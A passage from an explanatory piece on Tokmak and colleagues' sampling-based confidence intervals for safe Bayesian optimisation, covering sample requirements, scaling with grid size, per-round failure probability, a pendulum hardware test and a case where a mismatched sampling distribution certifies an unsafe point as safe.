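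Tokmak and colleagues apply the idea to the function itself, without a norm bound or a slope limit. They draw random functions that agree with the readings up to sampled noise and take the lowest and highest values at each grid point as the ends of the confidence interval. The number of samples needed depends on the number of grid points, N. For N = 1,000, the basic theorem requires 21,338 samples to give 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10%. A refinement counts how many samples touch the edge of the interval, which allowed sampling to stop at 674 in the same example.

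The basic requirement is roughly 20N samples for one function, where N is the number of grid points, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Four inputs with 20 settings each would take more than three million samples. The 10% failure probability also applies to each round separately, so the sum over 20 rounds can exceed 1. The hardware test tuned two parameters of a pendulum for 20 rounds without a violation.

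The method assumes that the true function is another independent draw from the distribution that produced the samples. That distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, so having the right prior does not guarantee that the assumption holds. The method can handle functions with jumps, provided that the sampled functions have them. If the engineer samples only additive functions in the two-input example and the three readings are exact, every sample has the value 0.2 at the corner. The band there shrinks to that value, and the algorithm certifies the corner as safe even though it is unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong sampling distribution to future work.
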